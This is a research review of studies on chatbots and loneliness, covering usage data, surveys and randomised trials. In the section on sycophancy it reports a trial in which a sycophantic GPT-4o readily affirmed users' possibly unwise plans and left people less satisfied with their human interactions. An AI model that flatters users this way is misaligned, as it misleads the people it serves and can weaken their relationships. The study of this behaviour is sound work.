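Usage records don't depend on what people remember or will admit to. Chatterji and colleagues (2025) classified 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations and found that only 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, compared with 28.8% for practical guidance, 24.4% for seeking information and 23.9% for writing, as summarised in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Zhao and colleagues also cite a 2025 study of emotional conversations by McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, as evidence that social conversations are a small fraction of the use of general-purpose assistants.

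Such records show what people talked about, but often not why. If a widower asks ChatGPT about his roses every evening because he is lonely, a classifier will label the conversations as gardening. It may also label a question about a boyfriend as companionship when the person only wants advice.

One company's records also leave out everything people say to other companies' agents. Adding records from companion apps would not fully fix this, because people don't always use products as advertised. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), a study of people with close ties to chatbots, found some using Replika as a writing assistant and ChatGPT as an emotional confidant.

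### How one group of users can produce very different figures

As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 people send an assistant a total of 200,000 messages in a month, and that 250 of them sometimes talk to it for company. Of these, 200 are occasional users who send 5 such messages each, and 50 are regular users who send 50 each. That makes 3,500 messages for company, or 1.75% of the total. Now suppose that ten of the 50 regular users write about their chats on Reddit, and that only five of the other 950 people post anything about the assistant, all of it about spreadsheets and recipes.

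| What a researcher counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Users who ever talk to the assistant for company | 25% |
| Users who often do | 5% |
| Messages sent for company | 1.75% |
| Reddit posts about company | 67% |

Every figure in the table is correct, but company can look like the main use or a negligible one, depending on which row a journalist picks. Lists that rank companionship as a top use of AI can arise in the fourth way if they rely on forum posts, because people who have grown attached to a chatbot have more reason to post about it than people who asked it for a recipe. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) studied Reddit discussions to learn how people get emotional support from chatbots, and they warn that people who post may not represent other users.

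The share of messages sent for company does not determine the share of people who send them. ChatGPT's 1.9% could come from a quarter of its users confiding in it occasionally, or from a small number who talk to it for hours.

### When people turn to a chatbot

Researchers at Data & Society, a US research institute, asked people who use chatbots for companionship or emotional support what time of day they used them. In the institute's essay *All the Lonely People*, they recall repeatedly hearing the answer "When I'm alone." People talked to chatbots late at night, when they couldn't sleep, after a work meeting or before a date.

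This does not mean all of them were lonely. Some wanted relief from being alone, while others were tired of other people and their demands, and enjoyed the chatbot as part of their time to themselves. People also do many private things when alone, such as writing a diary or looking up symptoms, so the answer would be unsurprising even if loneliness had little to do with it.

Talking to a chatbot at three in the morning displaces very little human contact, but someone who turns to one before a date may well have a friend who would love to hear about it. Some participants said they would rather talk to a close friend or a mental health professional but felt they could get neither. Others were relieved not to have to worry about being judged or burdening anyone. The researchers were often the first people participants had told about these chats.

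In a study of young people reported by the broadcaster KRDO, feeling like a burden predicted dependent use of AI, while loneliness and number of friends barely did. The tourists who hid their hurt feelings to protect the mood of a group trip were also trying not to burden others. If this reluctance is common, some people who confide in chatbots have plenty of friends but don't want to burden them.

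### Who they are

Pew Research Center's chart *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) shows that adults under 30 report getting emotional support from chatbots at about twice the rate of adults overall. Gottfried and colleagues found that roughly three-quarters of Americans aged 65 and over never use chatbots. Most of what researchers know about older people therefore comes from separate surveys and from trials that give participants an agent.

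Most people who talk to AI socially don't seem to use a companion app. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analysed answers from 467 adults in the United States and Britain who used text-based AI for social purposes. Of these, 75% named a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini as their AI companion, and 20% named a companion app. Participants spent an average of 5.5 hours a week talking to their companion.

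The people who felt closest to their AI were also the most likely to value it for being useful and efficient. This supports the suspicion that records of practical questions can come from people who also use the AI for company. Very few people in the closest group thought of the AI as an assistant. About two-thirds saw it as a friend, partner, spouse or sibling, but on average they were undecided about whether it could feel anything.

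Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *Chatbot Companionship*, surveyed 404 adults who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for a month or more, mostly Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI or Replika. Even in this group, companionship made up only 12% of the reasons people gave for starting, compared with 31% for curiosity about the technology and 26% for entertainment.

### What goes with loneliness among companion-app users

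Liu and colleagues measured loneliness with an eight-question version of the UCLA scale. Lonelier people had slightly longer sessions with their chatbots (a correlation of 0.10) but did not use them significantly more often. The researchers' model, which predicts loneliness from several factors at once, accounts for about half of the variance between people.

The strongest predictors of loneliness had nothing to do with chatbots. People were lonelier if they scored higher on neuroticism, a tendency to worry and feel low (a standardised coefficient of 0.36), and less lonely if they had more friends and relatives to rely on (−0.32). With these in the model, session length had a coefficient of 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero.

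However, people with more problematic use, which includes losing control over one's chatting and feeling bad when the chatbot is unavailable, were lonelier (0.17). Liu and colleagues suggest that longer sessions create more opportunities for problematic use, which makes people lonelier. If so, the effect of longer sessions along this path is tiny (0.018, with a confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.040). The same answers would also fit the opposite order, in which lonely people find it harder to stop chatting and so have longer sessions.

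The researchers also sorted the 404 users into seven types.

| Type | Share | Chatbot use | Loneliness | Other traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate | 23% | Average | Low | Outgoing, with strong social networks |
| Fulfilled dependent | 18% | High | Below average | Attached to the chatbot, but with adequate human contact |
| Lonely light | 15% | Average | High | Anxious, with low self-esteem |
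| Lonely moderate | 14% | Average | High | Socialise little and like chatbots |
| AI-wary light | 12% | Average to low | Low | Sceptical of AI and close to other people |
| Socially challenged frequent | 11% | Average, in short sessions | High | Trust few people and want companionship |
| Disengaged light | 8% | Low | Average | Curious, with brief and casual chats |

The fulfilled dependent users had the highest use and some of the highest scores for problematic use, yet they were less lonely than average and said that the chatbot had improved their dealings with other people. The lonely moderate users had similarly high scores for problematic use but were very lonely.

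However, the researchers used loneliness to help sort people into the seven types, so the types were bound to differ in it. The types also overlap heavily. The silhouette score, a common check for this, runs from −1 to 1 and is high when people resemble their own group much more than the nearest other one. Here it was −0.04, so the average user would have fitted about as well in a neighbouring type. The table is better read as a description of common combinations than as a way to diagnose anyone.

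Sahandi and Banks also found that loneliness had little to do with how people related to their AI. They sorted users into five groups by closeness and motives, and group membership explained only 4% of the variance in loneliness. The small group who felt closest to their AI were the least lonely, averaging 2.63 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.05 for the most detached group. This may be partly because people devoted to an AI count it as companionship when they answer the questionnaire.

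### Why these surveys can't settle cause

Gallup found that young people who used AI as a companion were lonelier than those who did not, though its researchers say they can't tell what causes the link. The closest group in Sahandi and Banks's sample had low loneliness, but the two findings are compatible because Gallup compared users with non-users, while Sahandi and Banks compared users with one another.

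A link close to zero, like the one between session length and loneliness, is just as hard to interpret. Suppose people who start using a companion app are one point lonelier than non-users, and the app then lowers their loneliness by one point. Users and non-users would be equally lonely when surveyed, and the app would appear to have no effect.

Surveys of current users also miss everyone who has stopped. Liu and colleagues could not include people who found their chatbot useless and deleted it after a week, or people who made friends and no longer wanted it. Their survey makes companion apps look better than they are if more people quit because they found the app useless, and worse if more quit because they had made friends.

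Liu and colleagues worry that some lonely light users may gradually lose trust in people and become socially challenged frequent users. They surveyed each person only once, so their data can't show anyone making that change. Researchers would have to survey the same people more than once, as in the surveys of Character.AI users.

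## Experiments lasting from minutes to a week

Experiments with random assignment can show whether talking to a chatbot makes people less lonely, which surveys of users cannot. De Freitas and colleagues ran the main short experiments on loneliness. Their 2026 article in the *Journal of Consumer Research* contains five studies. The detailed figures come from their 2024 working paper, which numbers the studies differently because it opens with an extra analysis of chat logs.

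### Loneliness in app reviews

Study 1 analyzed App Store reviews of companion apps and ChatGPT and was not an experiment. The researchers trained a language model to pick out reviews that mentioned loneliness. It detected such mentions in 19.5% of Replika's reviews, 1.4% to 5.4% of reviews of four other companion apps, and 0.4% of ChatGPT's. Replika reviews that mentioned loneliness averaged 4.7 stars, compared with 4.0 for the rest. They were also more likely to mention feeling heard (22%, compared with 6.5% of all Replika reviews).

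This suggests that some people value companion apps because they are lonely. It doesn't show that the apps help, since lonely people may be easier to please, and those who stayed lonely may have deleted the app without writing a review. In the chat logs, which come from an older app called Cleverbot, about 5% of 3,201 conversations contained an open statement of loneliness, and these typically lasted 23 minutes instead of 10. The logs also don't show whether the app helped, because they don't record how people felt afterwards.

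### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot, a stranger or YouTube

In April 2023, De Freitas and colleagues recruited adults for Study 2 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for money. Participants answered the three-question loneliness scale, adapted to run from 0 to 100, before and after spending 15 minutes in one of five ways. The chatbot, Jessie, ran on a version of GPT-3 and had instructions to be creative, interesting and very talkative.

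| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they took for a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Talking to a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

A fall of 7 points is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. In a newspaper article carried by To Vima, De Freitas gave the falls as 20 percentage points for the chatbot and 19 for a person, but these are percentages of the starting score, not percentage points.

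The chatbot clearly did better than doing nothing, but this is a weak comparison because sitting without a phone or anyone to talk to made people lonelier. The advantage over YouTube is less certain. The fall in loneliness was statistically significant after the chatbot and not after YouTube, but this does not establish that the two differ. Loneliness fell 3.7 points more after the chatbot, and the reported averages and test results imply a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 8 for that difference, so the chatbot could have been much better than YouTube or no better.

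The claim that the chatbot matched a person is also weakly supported. The two falls were almost equal, but the groups were so small that the true difference could be six or seven points in either direction, which is as large as the effect. The groups were small partly because the researchers excluded 305 of their 601 recruits, mostly for wrongly answering one confusing question about the study. They report that the results hold when these people are included.

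The stranger in the comparison was another paid volunteer who happened to be online at the same time. The researchers had told Jessie to be interesting and talkative, but they gave the stranger no such instruction. A friend who already knows about a participant's sick dog or awful manager would be harder to match.

Participants weren't especially lonely, with average starting scores between 32 and 43 out of 100. This could make the chatbot look less helpful than it is, because people who aren't very lonely have little room to improve. De Freitas and colleagues have since reported that the loneliest people benefited most. Some of the drop in their scores may have happened anyway, because people who give an unusually high score once tend to give a lower one next time. The finding is convincing only if equally lonely people in the comparison conditions improved less.

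### A chat every day for a week

Study 3, run in April 2024, used a newer model, GPT-4, and a version of Jessie that remembered earlier conversations. Each day for seven days, 314 people rated their loneliness before and after talking to Jessie for 15 minutes. Another 362 people rated their loneliness once a day without talking to Jessie.

On average, loneliness fell from 36.6 before a chat to 30.7 after it, a standardised effect of 0.20. The fall was largest on the first day and fairly steady after that. Scores after a chat were about 5 points lower than those of the comparison group, though on three of the seven days the difference could have been due to chance.

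The relief did not build up over the week. People in the comparison group, who only answered questions, became less lonely by about 1.4 points a day. In the researchers' statistical model, the loneliness scores that the chatbot group gave before each chat fell at almost exactly the same rate. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, describes the benefit as "acute rather than durable relief". The wording of the main claim also changed, from "consistently reduces loneliness" over a week in the working paper's abstract to "momentary reductions in loneliness after use" in the published abstract.

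The improvement in the comparison group also shows why asking people about loneliness repeatedly is a problem. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may have found the daily check-ins caring. People may also get tired of reporting that they feel left out. Without a comparison group, researchers would have mistaken either effect for a benefit of the chatbot.

The chatbot group spent about 20 minutes a day on their task and the comparison group about a minute and a half, so part of the difference may come from having a pleasant break. More people also dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than out of the comparison group (14%), which would make Jessie look more helpful than it was if those who disliked the chats left. The researchers got similar results when they included the dropouts and when they matched people in the two groups by age and other demographic details.

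### Whether feeling heard explains the relief

In Study 4, 1,381 people talked for 15 minutes to one of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4. The companion was again Jessie, which was caring and friendly. The assistant helped with any topic, but in a formal, unemotional way. The limited chatbot could only convert units, do basic arithmetic and correct grammar, and it declined all other requests. Afterwards, people rated how much they felt heard, with statements such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes", and how well the chatbot performed as a conversational partner, for example by keeping track of context.

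| Chatbot | Change in loneliness | Feeling heard (0–100) | Conversational skill (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | −8.7 | 70.6 | 82.3 |
| Assistant | −2.1 | 24.9 | 68.9 |
| Limited chatbot | +0.5 | 11.5 | 51.2 |

This study is better evidence than Study 2 because it had more than 400 people in each group. The companion lowered loneliness by 6.6 points more than the assistant did, a standardised difference of 0.38, so the relief does not come merely from chatting with a capable AI.

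The researchers then used a mediation test to estimate how much of that 6.6-point gap is due to feeling heard. People who got the companion scored 45.8 points higher on feeling heard than people who got the assistant. Among people who had the same chatbot and thought it equally skilled, each extra point of feeling heard went with about 0.13 points of extra relief. Multiplying the two numbers gives 6.1 points, with a confidence interval from 3.7 to 8.5, so feeling heard would account for most or all of the gap. The same calculation for conversational skill gives 1.2 points.

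Against the limited chatbot, the estimates are 7.9 points for feeling heard and 2.7 for skill. (The working paper's text attaches the 1.2 to the limited chatbot and the 2.7 to the assistant, but the ratings only fit the other way round.)

Random assignment supports only the first step, because the researchers could assign people to a chatbot but not to feeling heard. The second step, from feeling heard to being less lonely, is a correlation. The calculation assumes that nothing else both makes people feel heard and relieves their loneliness, but an amusing conversation might well do both. It also assumes that people felt heard before they felt less lonely. They rated their loneliness and the chatbot after the same chat, so some may have felt better for another reason and then rated Jessie a better listener because of it.

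Besides warmth, the chatbots differed in how human they appeared. While the companion prepared a reply, people saw "Jessie is writing". People using the other two chatbots saw a request to wait while the system processed their message, and a note on every reply that an AI system had generated it. Some of the extra relief may therefore come from Jessie's resemblance to a person. The assistant's weak result also does not mean that ChatGPT is poor company, since ChatGPT is usually much friendlier than an assistant instructed to avoid anything personal.

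### Whether participants guessed the purpose

People who answer questions about loneliness, chat with a caring companion and then see the same questions again can easily guess what the researchers hope to find, and some may report an improvement for that reason. De Freitas and colleagues partly addressed this problem with another experiment, in which 713 people answered the loneliness questions only after the chat. The average loneliness score was 25.6 among people who had talked to the companion and 36.9 among those who had talked to the limited chatbot, a standardised difference of 0.40.

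In Study 4, where people had also answered beforehand, the loneliness scores after the chat were 27.5 and 37.1. The early questions therefore made almost no difference, so they can't have produced the relief. People could still have guessed the purpose at the end, because they were asked about loneliness straight after a personal conversation with Jessie. The limited chatbot is also a weak comparison, because spending fifteen minutes with a chatbot that discusses only grammar and kilometres would be frustrating in itself.

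De Freitas and colleagues used a better comparison, journaling, in Study 5 of their published article. People who write a journal express their feelings and can guess that the writing is supposed to help, but they get no reply. The researchers found that the AI companion lowered loneliness more than journaling did, and they conclude that neither distraction nor the chance to express oneself is enough to explain the relief.

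All these loneliness experiments come from one team that built its own chatbot, so it matters that other researchers repeat them. The result may not hold over longer periods. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which a chatbot did no better than a one-sentence daily journal, and only texting a fellow student reduced loneliness.

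### People expected less relief than they got

Before the session in Study 2, participants predicted how lonely and how connected they would feel afterwards. The researchers combined the answers into a loneliness score (lower is less lonely). Those who talked to the chatbot expected to score 43.6 but scored 34.5. Those who talked to a person predicted their feelings fairly accurately (36.3 expected, 32.9 actual).

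People underestimated the benefit of YouTube by nearly as much (45.1 expected, 36.8 actual), so the finding doesn't seem specific to AI, though it is sometimes presented that way. People may expect too little from 15 minutes at a screen.

In Study 3, a separate group of 246 people saw a screenshot of the app and predicted how a week of daily chats would affect them. They expected loneliness to fall by 4.4 points per chat, but the actual average drop was 5.9. The difference is statistically significant when all answers are pooled, but not when the analysis accounts for each person's repeated answers over seven days. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's popularity had raised expectations by 2024. If so, the underestimate may have shrunk further since then.

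Expectations are probably low partly because people think software can't care about them. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) note that people see AI as incapable of the feelings and emotional investment that make support from others effective. In Study 2, participants reported more relief than they had expected, which makes it somewhat less likely that they were merely reporting what they expected. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that people who find AI more supportive than they expected become more inclined to choose it over a human next time.

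### The effect of knowing that a machine wrote the reply

In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a complex situation they were dealing with, then gave them a reply written by either a person or an AI. The researchers separately varied whether they told people the reply came from a person or an AI. AI replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but the same reply made people feel less heard when they believed it came from an AI.

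In that experiment, the two effects roughly cancelled out. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, point out that people felt equally heard by AI and by humans when the labels were true. In their own studies, onlookers rated replies to other people's troubles and good news, and found the AI replies more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, even with the AI label attached. Onlookers may mind the label less because the AI isn't responding to their own troubles.

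Other studies have also found the label effect. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, describe a 2025 experiment by Rubin and colleagues in which an AI wrote every reply but the replies were randomly labelled as human or AI. People found the replies labelled human more empathetic, though less so the more they suspected that the human had used AI to edit them. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, the label "AI" lowered the perceived empathy of medical advice by 0.27 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.12 to 0.42). A label naming both a human and an AI lowered it by about as much.

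That penalty is small compared with the effect of a chatbot's manner. In Study 4 of De Freitas and colleagues, people felt more heard by the companion than by the assistant, a difference of 1.9 standard deviations. People talking to the companion knew that it was software and still gave it 70.6 out of 100. The comparison with the penalty is rough because the two outcomes differ, but it suggests that a warm reply can make people feel much more heard than a cold one, even when they know it comes from a machine.

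It is less clear whether the label also reduces relief from loneliness. In Study 2, loneliness fell most among people who believed the chatbot was human, but only 37% of those in that condition believed the deception, and the researchers excluded the rest. The chatbot may have fooled the people who happened to have the best conversations with it, and they would have felt better even if they had known it was a chatbot.

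### Choosing human empathy and preferring the AI's

Outside the laboratory, people usually know whether they are writing to a person or a machine, and they choose between them. Wenger and colleagues gave participants that choice in their experiments. In the first, 152 people imagined 20 painful situations, such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. Each time, they picked a card from either a deck marked "HUMAN" or a deck marked "AI", then read and rated a sympathetic reply that really came from that source.

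Across four studies, people chose a human reply over an AI reply 57% to 62% of the time, even though they rated the AI replies as more empathetic and felt more heard after reading them. In the first two studies, the AI replies scored 0.8 to 0.9 points higher on a seven-point scale.

Those two studies compared the AI with fairly weak human replies. Five undergraduate research assistants had written 40 replies each, and the later ones were probably not their best. The AI's advantage shrank to about 0.2 points when the researchers used human replies that earlier raters had found highly empathetic or that crisis responders had written. It was about 0.3 points in the fourth study, in which 148 people described events from their own lives and later received replies written for them.

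Some critics of AI empathy argue that sympathy is valuable partly because it takes effort. Participants did feel more heard when they thought a reply had taken effort, especially a human reply. But they also thought the AI had put in more effort than the humans. Either they forgot that a chatbot writes a long, considerate message in seconds, or they were rating how much effort the message would have taken a person.

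Wenger and colleagues call the overall pattern a paradox, but the preference for humans is mild. People chose the AI about four times in ten, and in two of the studies roughly a quarter of participants chose it most of the time. People may also choose a human for reasons the ratings would not measure, such as wanting to know that somebody has thought about them, even if that person expresses it clumsily. And the AI had no reliable advantage over the better human replies in how connected people felt to the writer or how authentic the reply seemed.

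The people who wrote the replies were strangers, as was the person Jessie was compared with. Someone whose father has just died can usually choose between a chatbot and a brother who is also grieving, but none of these experiments offered that choice.

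## Randomised trials lasting several weeks

The short experiments ended before anyone's relationships had time to change. In several later trials, researchers randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot for two to six weeks, and in one they paid people to stop using AI assistants. Most of these trials measured loneliness with a version of the UCLA scale.

### Chatbots compared with other daily activities

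For *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) recruited 296 students in their first semester at university, when many have just left their friends and families. For two weeks, some students texted another first-year student chosen at random, some texted a chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence about each day. Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and had instructions to listen, validate feelings and behave like a supportive friend. Everyone completed the UCLA scale before the trial and on day 15.

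Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by about 2% both among those who texted the chatbot Sam and among those who kept a journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Only the fall in the peer group was statistically significant. If the three groups were about equal in size, the difference between any two has a margin of error of roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. The trial could therefore have missed a small advantage for either Sam or the journal.

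In Hepburn's podcast interview *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?*, lead researcher Ruo-Ning Li said that chatting with Sam eased students' negative moods more than journaling did. Li compares the chatbot to a "digital painkiller". But only the students who texted a peer felt less isolated and more positive overall.

However, Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, and De Freitas both point out that the peers had an advantage because they met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting. Most students were also not very lonely at the start, so neither Sam nor the peers had much loneliness to relieve. De Freitas adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Li told Hepburn that it did, and that it could pick up a topic such as a barbecue from days before.

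The researchers had a language model rate about 2,000 daily conversations for empathy. Sam's messages scored higher than those of the human partners, but students wrote less empathetically to Sam than to each other. Li and colleagues suggest that people may need to give empathy as well as receive it to feel less lonely. They did not test this directly, which would require randomly varying students' opportunities to give support.

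A simpler explanation is that a student who texts a classmate for two weeks has gained an acquaintance, which is exactly the kind of thing the UCLA scale covers. About a third of the peer group exchanged contact details. When the researchers left the chat rooms open for another week, 33% of the human pairs continued, compared with 14% of the students with Sam and 3% of those with a journal. A peer can also invite someone to a party. If gaining an acquaintance made the difference, a more empathetic chatbot would not have done better than Sam.

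Word games are a tougher comparison for a chatbot than writing one sentence a day, because people enjoy them more. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. The 155 people who finished did their assigned activity on an average of 6.6 days a week. They completed the full UCLA scale four times, and the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness at any point. The groups also did not differ on a broader measure of social health.

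The groups had 78 and 77 people, so the margin of error is about 0.3 standard deviations. Replika is therefore unlikely to have a large effect on loneliness in either direction, but it could have a small one. Everyone also had two interviews with a researcher about their social life, which could have helped both groups.

The Replika group did report a stronger wish for company after one week (1.95 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.46) and after two weeks (1.94 compared with 1.49), though not at the end. This is slight evidence against the worry that an agent reduces the desire to seek people out. But the questions only asked whether participants wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now", and some may have been thinking of Replika rather than other people.

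Guingrich and Graziano also tested whether lonely people anthropomorphise more, which is one step in the relief prediction. They found almost no correlation (0.03) between people's loneliness at the start of the trial and how humanlike they later found Replika. People who wanted company at the start found it more humanlike (a correlation of 0.40). Those who found it more humanlike thought it had done their relationships more good, but their social health scores did not support this. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group said they had kept using it, compared with 62% of the people who had played word games.

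Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, gave some of 486 American undergraduates a well-being app with a chatbot, called Flourish, for six weeks and put the others on a waiting list. Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, but slightly faster among students with the app. The standardised coefficient was only −0.03, and the confidence interval barely excluded zero.

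Flourish is also an odd example of artificial company because its chatbot suggests activities such as paying someone a compliment or having a meaningful conversation. Cachia and colleagues suspect that these activities helped to reduce loneliness. The comparison group was given no activity, so part of the benefit could come from taking part in something. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third, De Freitas, owns shares in it.

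### Voice, text and topic

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which all 981 adults talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral and professional voice, or a more expressive and engaging one. They also randomly assigned them to discuss any topic they chose, a daily personal prompt (such as what they were most grateful for), or a daily non-personal prompt (such as how historical events shaped modern technology).

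The researchers measured loneliness (on a scale from 1 to 4), time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The results of the randomised comparisons for loneliness and dependence are below, with approximate confidence intervals calculated from the reported test results.

| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 (−0.07 to −0.01) | −0.07 |
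| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 (−0.06 to 0.00) | −0.11 |
| Personal topics instead of any topic | +0.03 (0.00 to 0.06) | −0.06 |

These differences are tiny. Participants' loneliness averaged 2.22 at the start, with a standard deviation of 0.77, so a difference of 0.04 points would be about a twentieth of a standard deviation.

People became less dependent on a chatbot with a voice than on one without, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hearing a voice because the conversations also differed in content. About 47% of the text chatbot's messages were empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one. People also disclosed more about themselves in writing.

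The researchers also adjusted for how long people used ChatGPT when they compared the groups, which is a problem because usage differed between them. People spent 4.4 minutes a day with the text version, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Someone who types to ChatGPT for six minutes a day is therefore unusually keen, while someone who talks to it for six minutes is about average. Comparing the two brings back some of the differences between people that random assignment is supposed to remove.

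In the trial's better-known finding, which did not depend on random assignment, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier (coefficient 0.03), spent less time with other people (−0.05), and had higher scores for emotional dependence (0.10) and problematic use (0.04). Fang and colleagues adjusted for participants' earlier scores, so the link is not just a result of lonelier people talking more from the start. But participants chose how long to talk, so something else, such as a breakup during the trial, could have caused both the longer use and the worse outcomes.

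In this trial, people who were lonely at the start were usually still lonely at the end, but their scores had moved slightly towards the average. Journalists have sometimes made the finding sound worse. For example, Gizmodo's *Lonely People Are Better Off Texting Strangers Than Messaging a Chatbot* reports that people who were lonely before using chatbots ended up even lonelier.

Across all nine groups, people became slightly less lonely and also spent slightly less time with others. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because everyone used it, and the researchers mention holidays and the season as other possible causes. Participants also used ChatGPT for only 5.3 minutes a day on average, whereas the people in Sahandi and Banks's survey, who had chosen to use an AI companion, averaged about 47 minutes.

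### Warmer and more agreeable chatbots

If an agent's warmth relieves loneliness, a warm agent should help more over a month than a cold one. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* with 2,028 British adults, chosen to resemble the population. They changed the behaviour of the model Llama 3.1 using a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that can be added to or subtracted from a model's internal calculations. Adding it made the model joke, express feelings and show interest in a relationship, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant.

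Each participant talked to one of five versions of the model, from very cold to very warm, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomised whether participants discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model remembered earlier chats. Before and after the four weeks, participants answered questions about loneliness and their contact with friends and family, and the researchers combined the answers into a score for social health.

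People with the warm versions ended the month with social health 0.04 standard deviations higher than people with the cold versions (confidence interval −0.02 to 0.10). This result is much more informative than the null results with Sam and Replika because the interval is narrower. If warmth helped at all, it was probably by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The two groups did not differ in emotional health, which covers depression, anxiety and general well-being (0.00, from −0.05 to 0.05).

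Unexpectedly, people who talked about personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than people who talked about politics (−0.06, from −0.11 to −0.01). To find out whether the personal chats did harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 other people who had talked to the AI only once that month. The personal group's emotional health was about the same as theirs, and the politics group's was slightly better. It looks as though the personal chats did no harm but took the place of something mildly beneficial. This comparison is weaker than the others because people were not randomly assigned to the two studies. For the same reason, the trial can't show whether talking to any AI for a month, warm or cold, is better than not talking to one.

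The warm versions lost much of their advantage during the month. After the first chat, people rated them 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. People had come to like the warm versions a little less and the cold ones more. Chats with the warm versions also improved people's mood by an average of 2.5 points out of 100 more than chats with the cold ones, and this difference shrank too.

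Attachment did not fade in the same way. People with the warm versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points out of 100. This sadness grew, mostly in the final week, when they knew they were about to lose access. At the end, 44% of all participants spent extra time saying goodbye to their AI. Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and the typical model released in 2025 was not much colder.

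The researchers classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning that over the month they came to want the AI more but like it less. About a quarter of people would fit that description if wanting and liking each rose or fell at random, so this figure alone is little cause for alarm. The randomised comparison is more informative, with about one more person showing this pattern for every 23 who had a warm version instead of a cold one.

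Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, varied how much the AI agreed with users instead of how warm it was. Over three weeks, 1,364 American adults either had no AI to talk to or had 12 conversations about personal problems with a version of GPT-4o that was sycophantic (readily affirming what the user thought), neutral or challenging. The researchers chose topics in which the user might be about to do something unwise, such as ending a friendship, because agreement could do harm in those cases.

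At the end of the trial, people who used the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with their social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral AI (a standardised difference of 0.20, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.35). The sycophantic AI group did not spend less time with other people. They felt almost as well understood by the AI as by the people in their lives, and Ibrahim and colleagues think this comparison made their human conversations seem worse.

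The researchers asked about social satisfaction in weekly surveys, which the group without an AI did not take; it completed only the first and last surveys. The sycophantic AI may therefore have made people less satisfied, or the neutral AI may have made them more satisfied. Social satisfaction was also an exploratory measure. The sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ significantly on one of the trial's main outcomes, how well people felt understood by other humans.

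A single-session experiment by the same team shows how confiding might shift from people to software. After 592 people discussed a problem with one of the AIs, those who used the sycophantic version felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (a difference of 0.26 standard deviations). They also expected making a friend, partner or relative understand to take more effort (0.18). The researchers didn't check whether these people later confided less in those close to them, and in the three-week trial people did not withdraw from others.

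### Two weeks without AI assistants

All these trials gave an AI to people who might never have wanted one. Zhao and colleagues instead took AI away from people who already used it, in an experiment that ran from May to July 2026. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to do so for only one day. A browser extension blocked 36 addresses of AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

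Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of participants, a fifth had never used AI socially, and only 3% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. The experiment therefore tests how losing a useful tool affects people's social lives, and provides little evidence about the effects of losing a companion.

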